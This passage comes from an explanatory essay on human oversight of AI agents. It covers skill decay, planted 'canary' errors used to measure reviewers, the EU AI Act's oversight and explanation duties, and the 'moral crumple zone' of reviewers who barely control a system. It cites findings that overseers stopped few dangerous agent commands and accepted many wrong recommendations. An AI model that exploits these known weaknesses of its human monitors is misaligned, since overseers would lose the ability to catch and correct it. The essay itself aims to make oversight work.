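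In their view, employers should schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly work without AI. Employers should also choose overseers who know the work and don't benefit from approving it, and shouldn't reward them for how much they approve. Bainbridge similarly suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator, and thought the most reliable systems might need the most operator training.

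Practice without an agent reduces output more as agents improve. Suppose a programmer works without one for half a day of each five-day week. If the agent cuts the time per task by 18%, the programmer loses just under 2% of weekly output. If the agent triples the programmer's speed, the loss is about 7%. Employers will therefore be most tempted to drop the practice when agents are most capable, which is also when people have the fewest other chances to use their skills.

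AI-assisted work also gives little indication of who is losing skill or failing to gain it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers and points out that two people can produce the same AI-assisted work but have learned very different amounts. The results are consistent with the idea that supervised contests can distinguish such people when AI is banned, which supports testing overseers without AI too.

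Employers can also plant known errors, called canaries, in an agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches. This measures the catch rate directly, but a precise estimate takes many errors. If a reviewer catches 10 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%, so a company would have to pool results across a team or many months to detect a modest decline. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge staff. Bainbridge objected that artificial failures would make operators stop trusting the system.

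Mitchell and colleagues compiled their set of remedies from earlier research and didn't test it, so it is not yet known how well the whole set works. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search user only has to judge a document, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions while a plan is running. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that adapting is impossible.

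Another objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as models become better aligned. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that safety frameworks and laws require oversight now. Laws do require it, but that doesn't make the oversight effective.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The oversight duties in the EU AI Act apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide who receives public benefits. An agent that ranks applicants would normally count as high-risk, while a coding assistant or a flight rebooking agent normally would not.

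Article 14 requires the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
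- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. The right applies when an organisation relies on the output of certain high-risk systems for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain clearly what role the AI played and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant could use this right to find out how the agent's ranking contributed, but the article doesn't entitle the applicant to a new decision.

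The 2024 Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If the final amendment kept those dates, Article 14 doesn't yet bind companies as of December 2026.

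Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Commission's proposal did not change its August 2026 date. But the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the proposal also postponed the rules that define them, so it is unclear how far anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

### Can overseers do what the law expects?

The experiments described earlier suggest that people often struggle with each of the tasks in Article 14.

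| The overseer should be able to | What people did |
|---|---|
| Notice malfunctions | Testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands shown in Claude Code |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Clinicians trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of them |
| Interpret the output | People given explanations often accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones |
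| Override the system | Analysts chose the agent's preferred method 86% of the time, when either choice was defensible |
| Stop the system | Experienced Claude Code users interrupted about 9% of turns, with no record of how many harmful actions they missed |

Most of the people in these experiments weren't trained overseers of high-risk systems, and people with the competence and support that Article 26 requires might do better. But Article 14 mainly requires that people have the means to oversee a system, while the experiments measured how well people used such means. A developer could provide a stop button and a warning about automation bias, and the reviewer might still catch few errors. Mitchell and colleagues observe that governance frameworks rarely address whether overseers can realistically do what they are asked to do at each decision.

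Courts and regulators could read "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring more than this, and a test with planted errors would give the term a measurable meaning. This reading wouldn't require a person to approve every action, a requirement that Anthropic argues would add friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that position, but its own experiment on permission prompts supports it.

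Article 86 has a similar weakness. An organisation that copies an agent's stated reasons into its explanation may unknowingly mislead the applicant, because those reasons may not reflect how the agent reached its output. A log of the information the agent used and a record of what the human reviewer checked would be better evidence. An honest account of the AI's role should also make clear if the reviewer spent only five seconds on the case.

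### Who takes the blame?

Suppose a recruiter has to approve 200 of an agent's rejections in a seven-hour day, which leaves about two minutes for each. The recruiter has the authority to overrule the agent but little time to find a reason to do so. If a qualified applicant later complains, the company can point to the recruiter's approval.

Elish (2019) calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A nominal overseer absorbs the blame for a system they barely control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Bainbridge described the same combination in the control room, where operators had great responsibility but no chance to maintain the skills it required. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, adds that a human reviewer can make a flawed system look acceptable, so officials never have to show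 that it works.

The reply is that someone must answer for a decision, and being responsible gives a reviewer a reason to be careful. People solving mazes with an AI checked its answers more when a correct answer paid more. The Act also places its duties on the companies that develop and use the system, not on the individual reviewer. A company that gave its recruiter no training or support would itself breach Article 26 once the duty applied.

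This reply is convincing only if the reviewer can check the work. The students who judged answers to engineering exam questions also earned more for being right, but they mostly didn't know enough to check the answers. The company's duties also don't prevent it from disciplining the recruiter.

Green proposes requiring institutions to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. In the hiring example, the company would plant some wrongful rejections among the 200 and count how many the recruiter caught. If the recruiter missed most of them, the company would have to allow more time for each case or stop presenting the recruiter's approval as a safeguard.
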